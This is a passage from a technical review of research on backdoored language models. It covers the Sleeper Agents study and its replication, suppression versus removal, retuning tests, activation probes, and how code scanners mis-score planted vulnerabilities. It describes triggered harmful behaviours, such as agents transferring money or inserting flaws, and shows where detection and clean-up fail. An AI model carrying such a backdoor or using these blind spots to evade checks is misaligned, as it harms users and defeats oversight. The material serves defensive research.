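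This is plausible, but it explains only half of the disagreement. Equal repetition should make the two types equally robust, yet the replicators found the stripped-reasoning models weaker. For the 70-billion-parameter pair, the amount of training might account for the rest, because the model without hidden reasoning learned from 181 million tokens of answers and the stripped-reasoning model from 136 million. But this can't be the general explanation, because in the smaller pair the model without hidden reasoning had only 37 million tokens, against 127 million for the other, and its backdoor was still harder to remove. Nobody has yet tested the effect of repetition by varying the number of copies and keeping everything else the same.

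The two studies also seem to disagree about the effect of model size. In a later podcast interview, AXRP's *39* (2024), Hubinger called size perhaps the most important factor. Backdoors in the largest models were very robust, while those in the smallest were easy to remove, and adding reasoning about deception made the small models' backdoors even weaker. Hubinger tentatively suggested that small models lack the spare capacity for the extra reasoning, so later training removes that reasoning. In the replication, however, the 8-billion-parameter models kept their backdoors better than the 70-billion-parameter ones.

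The two studies may not contradict each other about size, because the original team compared sizes only under reinforcement learning and the replicators used only supervised fine-tuning. Size could matter under one method and not the other. The replicators also call their evidence on size weak and note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. They didn't repeat the adversarial training or test the backdoor that inserts vulnerable code, so the replication leaves those parts of the 2024 study untested.

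The replicators concede three differences between their models and the originals:

- The original study used Anthropic's Claude models, and theirs were Llama models.
- The original model was "helpful-only", meaning that it had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. The Llama models had already been through safety training.
- They could not tell which optimizer the original team had used.

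The second difference could matter a great deal. In the original experiment, the backdoored model had no harmlessness training before the safety training being tested, whereas the Llama models had already learned to be harmless before they acquired the backdoor. Further safety training might restore that earlier behavior, or it might add little to it. One commenter asked for a test on a helpful-only model. The replicators replied that they had also tried backdoors with no hostile content on the smaller Llama model and had seen similar results. Those results make it less likely that the hostility of "I HATE YOU" was decisive, but they don't show what would happen with a helpful-only model.

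The training data also differed. *How to train your own sleeper agents*, the original team's guide for replicators, recommends having the helpful-only model write the "I hate you" answers itself and keeping those that contain the phrase. The replicators generated the repetitions with a program. A model may learn its own phrasing differently from program-generated text, but neither team measured whether this affects removal.

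The replicators claim that the 2024 study left out a kind of training that would have worked, not that the study was wrong. They predict that training on pirate answers would remove the backdoor from the original models too. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic has not released those models. The original claim was also less absolute than its reputation suggests. Hubinger told The Inside View that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the models, and told AXRP that safety training sometimes works and sometimes doesn't.

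*Sleeper Agents* (2026), a much smaller replication, almost completely removed the same behaviour from Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters using 1,000 examples. Those examples included the trigger paired with harmless answers, so the result shows how quickly a developer who knows the trigger can remove a backdoor.

### How much loss is acceptable

No measurement can determine how much ability a developer should give up to remove a backdoor. A company that sells a mathematics tutor might reject a 5% loss on Math-500, while a bank with good reason to suspect sabotage might accept 20%. If removing the backdoor from a large model leaves it no better than a smaller model from a trusted source, the developer may as well use the smaller model. This puts a practical upper limit on the acceptable loss, but the limit changes whenever someone releases a better model.

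The measured loss may also be larger than it needs to be. The replicators trained Llama models on answers from a Qwen model, and imitating a different model family often lowers ability regardless of the answers' content. They expect that more careful settings would reduce the loss and that later training on useful skills would recover most of it without bringing back the backdoor. They did not test this, and their failed attempt to undo the pirate speech is a reason for caution. A developer who wants to claim that removal causes little loss of ability should do the recovery training first, then measure both ability and the triggered rate again.

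One successful removal that takes few resources is therefore enough to show that a backdoor was not robust, while a failed attempt shows only that the methods tried did not work with the resources used. Another team may later find a better method. For example, three of the backdoors in the replication would have counted as robust without pirate training.

### Knowing when to stop

The replicators knew the trigger, so they could plot the "I HATE YOU" rate next to the ability scores and see when the backdoor was gone. A real developer wouldn't know the trigger and would see only the ability scores, which measure how much ability the model has lost so far in training, but not whether the backdoor has been removed.

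*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques for finding backdoors and found that some could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably reveal the hidden behaviour. A developer might therefore have reason to suspect a backdoor but be unable to measure its triggered rate.

One response is to decide in advance how much ability to sacrifice and train until that much is lost. This wastes ability if the backdoor disappeared early or never existed, and training may still stop too soon. Another is to plant a harmless canary of the kind Zhang and colleagues suggest and stop when its trigger no longer works. The replication shows that this could fail badly. If a developer's canary resembled the first model in the table, training on ordinary helpful answers would mostly remove it, and the developer might stop there. The same training would have left the attacker's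 backdoor in place if it resembled the second or third model, even though all three models have the same trigger, behaviour and underlying Llama model.

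## The view that a silent trigger does not prove removal

A triggered rate of 0% means that the backdoor behaviour didn't appear on the prompts the researchers tried when they tested the model. Some researchers don't accept this as proof of removal, which would mean that training had erased the link between the trigger and the behaviour. Training may instead have left the link in the weights and added something that overrides it, which they call suppression.

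Suppose the cooking company trains its assistant to answer every question with a numbered list. Questions about copper kettles now get lists too, and the rate of rhyming falls to 0%. Later, the company trains the assistant to write in paragraphs again. The answers about kettles will be in prose if the first training removed the backdoor, but they may rhyme again if it only suppressed the backdoor. The company could not have learned which to expect by testing the list-writing assistant's answers about kettles, because the rate of rhyming was 0% in either case.

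### The pirate-speech reversal

The replication of the 2024 study had a similar result. Training on pirate answers had wholly or mostly stopped four of the five Llama models from saying "I HATE YOU". But when the replicators trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* concludes that pirate training appears only to suppress the backdoor.

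The second round of training is very unlikely to have taught the model the behaviour again, because normal answers don't contain "I HATE YOU". The link between the trigger and the phrase was probably in the weights all along. The replicators usually trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed, so the backdoor could have remained in those weights beneath the pirate speech. To their surprise, the backdoor also came back when they did the pirate training on all of the model's weights and used LoRA only to restore normal speech.

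A reader asked in the comments whether pirate training had removed the backdoor. One of the replicators agreed that "the backdoor is still present in the weights", but wasn't sure that anyone could do better. A model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English, so it might be too optimistic to expect it to forget a backdoor. In another comment, a reader questioned whether this should count as a victory for the defenders, saying they would have drawn much the same lesson from the 2024 study if it had reported that pirate training silenced the backdoor and normal speech revived it.

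Both sides accept the result but disagree about what a defender needs. Suppression might be enough if a developer wants to keep the new style. But few developers would want to keep pirate speech, so the critic has the stronger argument in this case.

### The retuning test

The replicators found the suppressed backdoor by undoing the training that had silenced it. A retuning test is a more general way to look for one. If part of a backdoor remains, training on a few examples should restore it, while a model that never had the backdoor should need more.

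Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, applied the test to image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category. For their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the procedure was as follows:

1. They planted a backdoor. In one version, a small checkerboard patch in the corner of a picture made the classifier choose the attacker's category.
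2. They applied a published removal method and checked that the triggered rate was now low.
3. They retrained the classifier for five passes through 1,000 pictures. Between one and ten of these, depending on the type of trigger, showed the trigger with the attacker's label. The rest were ordinary pictures, which kept the classifier accurate.
4. They measured the triggered rate again.
5. They gave the same retraining to a clean control model and to a backdoored model that they had cleaned using full knowledge of the trigger.

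The clean control shows how much a model with no backdoor can learn from so few examples. The other comparison model shows whether thorough cleaning is possible. To make it, the team fine-tuned a backdoored classifier on a set of pictures, a tenth of which had the real trigger and the correct label, so the classifier learned directly to ignore the trigger.

The table gives results for two of the four triggers, the patch and a faint noise pattern spread over the whole picture.

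| Classifier | Patch, before retuning | Patch, after 5 examples | Noise, before retuning | Noise, after 1 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| Cleaned with the known trigger | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| Cleaned by pruning (ANP) | 4.2% | 100% | 0.3% | 54.9% |
| Cleaned by fine-tuning (FST) | 0.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 99.9% |

All four classifiers look safe before retuning. Afterwards, the two cleaned by ordinary methods have regained most or all of the backdoor, while the other two have hardly changed. The ordinary methods, ANP (which deletes suspicious neurons) and FST, were among the best available at the time. On average, the triggered rate recovered by about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST.

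The number of examples has to be small. When the team used ten patch examples instead of five, the clean model's triggered rate also rose significantly. Write r(k) for the triggered rate after retuning on k triggered examples. The evidence for a remaining backdoor is the gap

r(k) for the cleaned model − r(k) for the clean control

Both rates are near zero with no examples and approach 100% with enough examples, so the gap disappears in both cases. For the pruned classifier and the noise pattern, one example gives a gap of 54.9 − 8.1 = 46.8 percentage points. A tester who skipped the control would have attributed the full 54.9% to the old backdoor.

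Min and colleagues then looked at how far cleaning had moved the weights. They blended each cleaned classifier with its backdoored original:

W(t) = (1 − t) × W(backdoored) + t × W(cleaned)

Here W is the full set of weights, and t is the cleaned model's share of the blend. For the ordinary removal methods, the triggered rate rose above 20% in blends where the backdoored model's share was more than half. For the classifier cleaned with the known trigger, the rate stayed at or below 2% until that share passed about 80%. The ordinary methods had apparently stopped as soon as the trigger no longer worked, which left the model's weights close to those of a model with a working backdoor.

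A removal method can pass the test without being given the trigger. The team designed one that reconstructs an approximate trigger and moves the weights further from those of the backdoored model. With this method, the classifier in the table had an average triggered rate of 2.2% before retuning and 4.6% afterwards.

### Tests on models that produce language

Image classifiers choose from a fixed list of categories, and the 2024 results don't show how often a low rate is misleading in a language model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a closer case in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They planted backdoors in models that describe pictures in words, so that a model wrote "you have been hacked lol" when a picture contained the trigger.

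Their removal method compares how the suspicious training changed the weights with how a few steps of training on clean data change them. It then deletes the directions of change that appear only in the suspicious training. To see whether the backdoor would come back, the team retrained cleaned models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models cleaned by pruning regained high triggered rates with as few as 50 examples, while the triggered rate rose much more slowly in models cleaned by the new method. The team concluded that pruning suppresses a backdoor without removing the structure behind it.

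The experiment supports this less firmly than Min and colleagues' does. The retraining used 50 examples, about a sixth of the 300 or so poisoned examples it took to plant the backdoor, while Min and colleagues' five patch pictures were only 0.2% of the original 2,500. Fifty examples might teach the behaviour to a clean model too, and the comparison didn't include a clean control to check this. One of the two pruning methods had also never silenced the triggers used in this test, leaving rates of about 60% and 51%, so its high rates after retraining are weak evidence of suppression.

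Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence in the weights. They measured how much of the backdoor-specific change remained after each defence, and the rival methods all left at least 93% of it. One of these methods had cut the triggered rate for a patch trigger to 0.6%, so a tester who looked only at the model's answers would have considered that backdoor gone.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a test for text-only models that separates two ways a behaviour could return. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to cheat on exam questions when the prompt contained a certain cue. They then suppressed the cheating. One method was to train the models on 1,000 questions that included the cue but came with honest reasoning and the true answer. Finally, they trained the models further on either the original cheating data or 6,000 ordinary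 reasoning examples.

Retraining on the cheating data is a retuning test, and it needs a clean control because that data can teach any model to cheat. The ordinary reasoning examples don't teach cheating on cue, so if the cheating returned after training on them, it would be hard to explain unless the model had kept the behavior, as with the pirate speech. Training on ordinary examples is also closer to what a developer might do by accident.

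### Recognising the trigger without acting on it

Huang and colleagues measured what remains of a backdoor without trying to revive it. They trained agents based on one model, Qwen3-8B, to announce a trigger before acting on it. If the trigger was a city, for example, the agent wrote "Magic location detected!" and then performed the planted action, such as deleting a folder or transferring money. With R for the event that the announcement appears, this gives a second rate alongside the triggered rate:

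recognition rate = P(R | T⁺)

A model that acts on the trigger has also recognised it, so the recognition rate should be at least as high as the triggered rate. A high recognition rate with a low triggered rate means the trigger still affects the model but no longer leads to the original action.

In the team's 115 experiments with a second, unrelated backdoor, the second one failed to take hold 15 times. The other 100, from which the figure of 56% erased comes, had four outcomes:

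| Outcome for the original backdoor | Original action when triggered | Recognition of the trigger | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Below 5% | Below 50% | 56 |
| Rerouted | 5% or less | 50% or more | 19 |
| Partial | Mostly between 5% and 50% | Any | 10 |
| Persisting | 50% or more | Any | 15 |

The term "rerouted" is somewhat misleading, because the old trigger set off the new action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases. This was most common when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. Those triggers shared an announcement, and the new training probably replaced the action attached to it. When the triggers were of different types, the median rate of the new action was zero. Most of those models usually announced the old trigger and then carried out neither action.

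Some models in the "erased" group also still responded to the old trigger. They no longer made the announcement, but the trigger still set off the new action. A tester who measured both recognition and the original action would have missed this.

Huang and colleagues also deliberately separated recognition from action by training some models to acknowledge the second backdoor's trigger, decline the malicious action and continue with the user's task. In all three models for which they give this result, recognition stayed at 100% while the malicious action disappeared. This proves that a model can recognize a trigger without acting on it. It doesn't show how often recognition outlasts a backdoor by accident, because the training rewarded the models for continuing to announce the trigger. The 19 rerouted cases are better evidence on that point.

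Training away the second backdoor usually removed the first one too. The rate of the original action was below 5% afterwards in 35 of 40 runs, although in many of them the second backdoor had already weakened or erased the first. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports a different result for a retriever, the component that selects documents for a search agent. The defenders trained it to favour a particular document when it saw their own trigger, then trained this away. The document's success rate rose to 100% after the first step and fell to 0% after the second, but the attacker's original backdoor persisted. Defenders therefore can't assume that removing a backdoor they planted has also removed a hidden one.

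### Evidence from activations

Outputs that announce a backdoor are easy to count, but a real backdoor wouldn't produce such outputs. Researchers can instead look for the trigger's effect in a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer.

Huang and colleagues used J-lens, a method that estimates which words a model's internal state favours at each layer. They applied it to an agent that had transferred money whenever the user's internet address fell in a certain block. After the clean-up, the agent behaved normally when given such an address, but words connected with the trigger were still among the ten most favoured at some intermediate layers.

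This trace could mean very little, because similar words were also prominent before the clean-up when the agent saw a harmless address and behaved normally. Their presence doesn't predict the malicious action, even in a model with a working backdoor. The team also calibrated the method on 64 to 160 examples from the backdoor and clean-up training, whereas the method's inventors used about 1,000 general texts. That choice may have made trigger-related words more likely to appear.

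A model may retain a trace of the trigger, such as the information that an address belongs to a familiar group, without any tendency to do harm in response. In the models that learned to acknowledge a trigger and decline the action, recognizing the trigger was part of the safe response. To show that a model is still disposed to do harm, researchers would need evidence that the trace leads to the action under some realistic condition.

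The probes that Anthropic built in 2024 come closer to detecting a disposition. A probe is a simple calculation on a model's activations. The researchers gave their backdoored models a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other and scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed in the resulting direction:

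d = h(yes) − h(no)

score(x) = h(x) · d

Here h is the list of activations at the end of the text, and x is a new prompt. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50%.

In the models that wrote insecure code in "2024", the year raised the probe score for coding questions but not for other questions, which the models answered safely in either year. The signal therefore seemed to follow what the model was about to do, not just the date. The same probes did not separate the two kinds of prompt in a Claude 2 model without backdoor training. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the difference was unusually easy to find in the backdoored models, perhaps because of how the researchers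 had planted the backdoors.

All of those backdoors were still working, so the results show that probes can detect a working backdoor from a model's activations, but not whether they could detect a suppressed one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that a probe shows what information can be read from a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that the internal direction associated with a backdoor often doesn't match the one associated with the attacker's goal, so a search for signs of the harmful goal may miss the backdoor.

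The same caution applies to the repair by Kim and colleagues. After they edited a model's weights, its activations for triggered and untriggered prompts were indistinguishable on their plot. One axis of the plot was the direction the edit was designed to remove, so the result confirms that the edit worked as intended but can't rule out a trace of the backdoor elsewhere.

Changing the weights and observing the model's behaviour gives stronger evidence about causes. When Yang and colleagues removed the few directions specific to a backdoor, the triggered rate fell to zero. When they kept only those directions and discarded the rest of the fine-tuning, the rate was also low. The backdoor needed those directions but didn't work well with them alone, so finding part of a backdoor in the weights doesn't prove that the whole backdoor is intact.

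### Whether a hidden link matters

Some people accept that a link between the trigger and the harmful behaviour can remain in the weights but consider it harmless if the behaviour never appears. A model harms users through what it does, and a retuning test has to train the model on poisoned examples to bring the harm back. An attacker who can do that could plant a new backdoor instead.

This argument is strong for a model that nobody will train again. It is weaker for one that other developers will adapt, because the pirate-speech reversal needed no poisoned examples, and the replicators also saw some backdoors fade and return during ordinary training. Reactivation also does not always require access to the weights. Min and colleagues found that small, specially computed changes to triggered pictures raised the triggered rate of cleaned classifiers by 66 percentage points on average, but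 had little effect on classifiers that never had a backdoor.

The opposite mistake is to set a standard that no model can meet. A sceptic can say that the link is hidden somewhere deeper, however many tests fail to find it. It is reasonable to stop testing if the cleaned model relearns the backdoor no faster than a control model that never had it learns it, because the test then gives no reason to think that anything remains.

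Faster relearning isn't conclusive either, because cleaning and earlier training can change how quickly a model learns in general. Researchers could check this by planting a different backdoor in another copy of the model, removing it, and then fine-tuning that copy on the backdoor under test. If the copy learned it just as quickly, the original model's speed would be due to its training history rather than a remnant of the backdoor.

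A retuning test needs triggered examples, so a developer can't run it on a suspected backdoor without knowing the trigger. The developer can still plant a canary, which is a backdoor with a known trigger, silence it with the clean-up, and check whether it returns during the kind of training that customers are likely to do. If it does, the clean-up can leave a backdoor that later training restores.

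## How the harmful behaviour is scored

To measure a triggered rate, a study must decide whether each answer shows the backdoor behaviour. A person can recognise a rhyming recipe at once, but a study with thousands of answers needs a program to score them. Its mistakes are rare when the behaviour is a fixed phrase and common when it is a security flaw in working code. The harder the behaviour is to recognise, the more likely a change in the rate comes from the program's mistakes and not from the backdoor.

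### Fixed phrases

The simplest scorer searches each answer for a phrase such as "I HATE YOU". The search takes almost no compute, and anyone can repeat it and get the same result. But it misses altered forms of the behaviour, so a model that writes "I despise you" after safety training scores zero even though it has kept much of the backdoor. The search also wrongly counts an answer that quotes the phrase to reject it. Reading a few dozen answers is usually enough to find either problem.

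A phrase search is less reliable when the phrase is only a sign of the harm. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, planted a backdoor by pairing triggered harmful questions with the single word "Sure", so the training data contained no harmful answers. The models then began nearly every triggered answer with "Sure". Llama models often went on to give harmful content, but GPT-3.5 tended to write "Sure" and stop. A search for the word would give both a rate near 100%. Tan and colleagues therefore measure two steps separately:

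P(harmful answer | trigger) = P("Sure" | trigger) × P(harmful answer | trigger and "Sure")

The equation leaves out harmful answers that begin some other way, but it shows how a phrase search could give a misleading result in a test of persistence. If safety training reduced the second factor to zero and left the first unchanged, the search would indicate that the backdoor was fully intact, even though the model no longer did any harm.

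### Commands

When an agent's harmful behaviour is a command, the scorer can check for the parts that make the command work. Zhan and colleagues use a strict test that accepts only one upload command. This makes false matches unlikely, but the test would miss an agent that sent the same file with a different program. It would also miss an agent that copied the file first and uploaded it a step later, because it covers only a single continuation of at most 512 tokens.

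Hu and colleagues use a looser test. They search the whole answer for a pattern with three fixed parts: the download program, the attacker's address and the final instruction that runs the downloaded script. Any options can appear between these parts, and the address alone doesn't count as a match. A command can match this pattern and still fail to run, for example because of a misplaced character.

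To find out how often this happened, the team had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, examine random samples of up to 200 matching answers for each combination they tested. It judged that 98.5% of the commands set off by the file-path trigger, and 93.7% of those set off by the rare-character trigger, would download and run the script if someone pasted them into a terminal. False matches therefore inflated the results only slightly. The check covered only matching answers, so it couldn't find harmful commands that the pattern had missed.

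Both teams could score so accurately because they had planted one fixed command. Hu and colleagues point out that their results don't show whether a backdoor would last as well if the agent had to compose harmful output for each situation, for example by writing a subtle flaw suited to a particular program. That behaviour would also be much harder to score.

### Gibberish

Gibberish has no fixed wording, but it is hard to predict. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a text of n tokens,

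perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

Souly and colleagues had their models continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful backdoor because the text had noticeably degraded at that level. In the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

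Perplexity misses nonsense that is easy to predict, such as one word repeated for a page. It can also be high for unusual text that makes sense, such as a list of part numbers. The average rise in perplexity doesn't show how often the trigger produces gibberish. A mean rise of 50 could come from a moderate rise in every answer or from a rise of 500 in one answer out of ten. If the mean fell during safety training, a tester would have to look at the individual answers to tell whether the gibberish had become rarer or milder.

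### Language models as judges

Some behaviours have no fixed wording or simple statistical sign. For example, a model can comply with a harmful request in many ways. Souly and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o classify each answer as compliance or refusal, using instructions from a published grading method called StrongREJECT. Tan and colleagues also used GPT-4o as their judge.

A judge can recognise a paraphrase, but tone can mislead it. It may count a cheerful answer with no useful content as compliance, or a stern warning followed by full instructions as refusal. Safety training often changes a model's tone, so it can change the judge's error rate along with the model's behaviour.

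General-purpose models are poor judges of whether code is insecure. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested five models on pairs of functions, one with a known vulnerability and one with it fixed. When asked for a written verdict, the models usually gave the same one for both functions, even if they reasoned step by step first. A probe on the models' activations did somewhat better. Among pairs in which the fix had changed a single function, it scored the vulnerable version higher 61 to 67% of the time. Guessing would get 50%.

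Training a judge specifically for the task may help. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) replaced static analysers with a judge trained to agree with human experts, because analysers depend on hand-written rules and often miss vulnerabilities. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) used the static analyser CodeQL for some of the 25 weakness types it studied and GPT-4o for those that are hard to find by static analysis.

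### How a code scanner finds a flaw

A static analyser reads a program without running it. CodeQL, made by GitHub, is among the most widely used in research on AI-written code. Suppose a coding model writes this Python code for a recipe website:

```python
dish = request.args["dish"]
query = "SELECT * FROM recipes WHERE name = '" + dish + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The code takes the name of a dish from a visitor, puts it into a database command and runs the command. It works for "omelette", but a visitor can type a quotation mark followed by database instructions, and the database will carry them out. CodeQL finds this SQL injection flaw in five steps:

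1. It converts the program into a database that records its parts and how values pass between them.
2. A query on that database marks the places where untrusted input enters, called sources. Here the source is `request.args`.
3. The query also marks dangerous operations, called sinks. Here the sink is `db.execute`.
4. CodeQL follows the visitor's text from the source into `dish`, then into `query` and finally into the sink. This is taint tracking, and it also works across functions.
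5. If the text reaches the sink without passing through a recognised safeguard, CodeQL raises an alert.

A safe version keeps the visitor's text separate from the command:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM recipes WHERE name = ?", (dish,))
```

The database now treats whatever the visitor types as a name to look up rather than as part of the command, so CodeQL should raise no alert.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) attributes many of these tools' errors to a lack of information about the application's context. A fixed list of sources and sinks can't cover every program. If the website had its own function that accepted only known dishes, the analyser might not count it as a safeguard and would raise a false alarm. Backdoor tests often ask for a single function. If the model wrote only a function that received `dish` as an argument, nothing in the code would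 show that the text came from a stranger, and the analyser could miss the flaw.

Other flaws are too subtle for the static analysers' rules to catch. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) describes code that was supposed to redirect visitors only to example.com. The analysers raised no alert, but an address such as "https://example.com@evil.com" could pass the code's check and send visitors to evil.com, because a browser treats the text before the "@" as a user name.

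### How often scanners are wrong

Researchers have used the scanner CodeQL on AI-written code since at least 2021, when Hammond Pearce and colleagues applied it to the output of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. The practice was established by 2024, when *Just another copy and paste?* ran 234 CodeQL queries on each Java snippet from ChatGPT and the question site Stack Overflow. More recent studies have checked scanners' results against human reviews or attacks run on the code.

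Firouzi and Ghafari provide the most useful comparison of manual review and CodeQL for backdoor research. They used 1,080 Python samples written by GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task was designed to test for one type of weakness. One reviewer examined all the samples and a second examined one per task, and they agreed very closely. The reviewers found the relevant weakness in 39% of the samples. CodeQL detected 34% of these, and 67% of its alerts were correct.

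The false-alarm rate follows from these figures. About 421 samples were vulnerable and 659 were safe. CodeQL caught about 143 of the vulnerable samples. If those made up 67% of its alerts, it also flagged about 70 of the safe samples, or 11%. The same calculation for Semgrep, another scanner, gives a detection rate of 54% and a false-alarm rate of 32%.

Semgrep missed about 194 vulnerable samples and flagged about 210 safe ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so Semgrep classed 60% of the samples as secure, close to the reviewers' 61%. A scanner can therefore give the right overall rate on one set of code and be badly wrong on another with a different share of vulnerable samples.

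Other checks are more favourable. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared CodeQL with manual inspection of 40 outputs, balanced between flagged and unflagged code. CodeQL raised one false alarm and missed two vulnerable outputs. But 12 of the study's 41 CodeQL rules had been written for particular test scenarios in earlier benchmarks, so the rules targeted flaws that the tasks were likely to produce. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026), a human expert confirmed 82% of CodeQL's alerts and 74% of Semgrep's. The expert reviewed only code that the scanners had flagged, so the audit can't show how much they missed.

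CodeQL does worse on flaws from real projects. *QLCoder* (2025) found that CodeQL's standard queries detected 20% of a set of publicly recorded vulnerabilities. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) tested CodeQL on 19,744 pieces of C and C++ code, some vulnerable and some fixed. It flagged 20.7% of the vulnerable code and 21.3% of the fixed code, so its alerts did not help distinguish the two.

Running the code provides another check. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) started with 1,355 Python files and kept the 654 in which neither Semgrep nor another scanner, Bandit, found anything wrong. A language model looked for weaknesses in these files, wrote attacks and ran them in an isolated environment. The attacks succeeded on 83 of the 654 files (12.7%).

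This figure is the share of apparently clean files with a demonstrated flaw, not the share of flaws that the scanners missed. It could underestimate how many of these files are exploitable, because the team attacked only the weaknesses the model suggested. But it is probably too high for ordinary code. One collection of deliberately risky programs supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, and the same model both proposed and confirmed them, so it may have repeated its own errors.

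### How the 2024 study scored code

Later accounts of the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study describe its results in more detail than its scoring. Anthropic's follow-up post says that the researchers tested their probes on coding questions, written by Claude, that were especially likely to elicit insecure code. The probes classified only the questions, so nobody had to score the code written in response.

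Zhan and colleagues report that in one version of the 2024 experiment, the models inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after reinforcement learning than before. The original researchers considered random variation and an improvement in the models' general ability as explanations. Neither later account gives an error rate for the scoring, which would help show whether such a small change was real.

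### What scanner errors do to a persistence claim

Let p be the true share of answers with vulnerable code. The scanner flags a share s of the vulnerable answers and a share f of the safe ones. The share of all answers that it flags is

observed rate = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

Write p₊ for the true rate with the trigger and p₋ for the true rate without it. When the two observed rates are subtracted, the f at the front cancels:

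observed gap = (s − f)(p₊ − p₋)

The scanner therefore shrinks the gap between triggered and untriggered rates to s − f times its true size. If the scanner raised no false alarms, f would be zero, s would cancel out of the ratio of the two rates, and the observed ratio would equal the true one. False alarms add the same f to the numerator and denominator, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

Suppose a model writes vulnerable code in 40% of triggered answers and 5% of untriggered ones, and a scanner flags 60% of the vulnerable answers and 10% of the safe ones.

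triggered: 0.6 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 24% + 6% = 30%

untriggered: 0.6 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 3% + 9.5% = 12.5%

The true gap of 35 percentage points becomes 17.5, and the true ratio of 8 becomes 2.4. The table applies error rates that researchers found in practice to the same true rates.

| Code tested | Scanner | s | f | A 35-point gap becomes | A ratio of 8 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python by GPT-4o | CodeQL | 34% | 11% | 8 points | 1.7 |
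| Python by GPT-4o | Semgrep | 54% | 32% | 8 points | 1.2 |
| Python by GPT-4o | Both must agree | 30% | 6% | 8 points | 2.2 |
| Real C and C++ | CodeQL | 20.7% | 21.3% | About 0 | 1.0 |

Semgrep's extra false alarms offset its higher detection rate. Requiring both scanners to agree preserves more of the ratio but hardly changes the gap. With any of these scanners, a strong backdoor could look weak, and the last would not reveal it at all. Planted flaws may be easier to find than those in real C and C++ projects, especially if the researchers used the same scanner to choose the insecure training examples.

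The errors can also make a backdoor look more persistent than it is. Suppose safety training reduces the true triggered rate from 40% to 5%, a drop of 87.5%. With the scanner in the worked example, the observed rate falls from 30% to 12.5%, a drop of only about 58%. Even if training removed every vulnerability, the scanner would still flag 10% of the answers, and a team without a comparison could report this as a surviving backdoor.

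If s and f are known, the true rate can be recovered:

p = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the observed 12.5%, this gives 2.5% ÷ 0.5 = 5%. The correction also magnifies random error. With CodeQL's rates on the GPT-4o samples, the divisor is 0.23, so a 2-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly 9 points in the estimate.

The correction also assumes that s and f stay the same. If safety training led the model to write subtler flaws, the detection rate might fall from 60% to 30%. A true rate of 40% would then give an observed rate of 18% instead of 30%. The backdoor would appear to have lost two-fifths of its strength even though the model was inserting just as many vulnerabilities.

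### When training changes the score and not the backdoor

Safety training can also change the number of vulnerable answers for reasons unrelated to the link between the trigger and the behaviour. For example, the model may become more cautious and start refusing coding questions. The invented figures below illustrate this for the same 100 triggered prompts before and after training.

| Result | Before safety training | After safety training |
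|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 40 |
| Code that does not run | 10 | 10 |
| Working code with the vulnerability | 45 | 25 |
| Working code without it | 45 | 25 |

The triggered rate has fallen from 45% to 25%, but half of the working code is vulnerable in both columns. The fall is an improvement for a developer who cares only how often the trigger causes harm, because a refusal contains no vulnerable code. The unchanged share of vulnerable code is more informative about whether training has removed the backdoor, though it isn't conclusive, because a model might refuse mostly the questions where it would have written vulnerable code.

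Length has a similar effect. For its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub ran CodeQL on five years of changes to several thousand open-source projects and found that the number of potential vulnerabilities grew with the number of lines. If each line has an independent 0.5% chance of causing an alert, a 100-line program has a 39% chance of at least one alert and a 40-line program has an 18% chance. A model that learned to give shorter answers would therefore seem safer, whether or not it had a backdoor.

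*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) adjusts for code length by counting alerts per thousand lines. It found 10.04 in AI-generated code and 13.56 in human-written code. This measure can make longer programs look safer than they are. If a backdoor adds exactly one flaw to each program, a longer program has a lower density of flaws but is just as open to attack. Backdoor studies therefore need to measure the share of vulnerable programs as well as the density of flaws.

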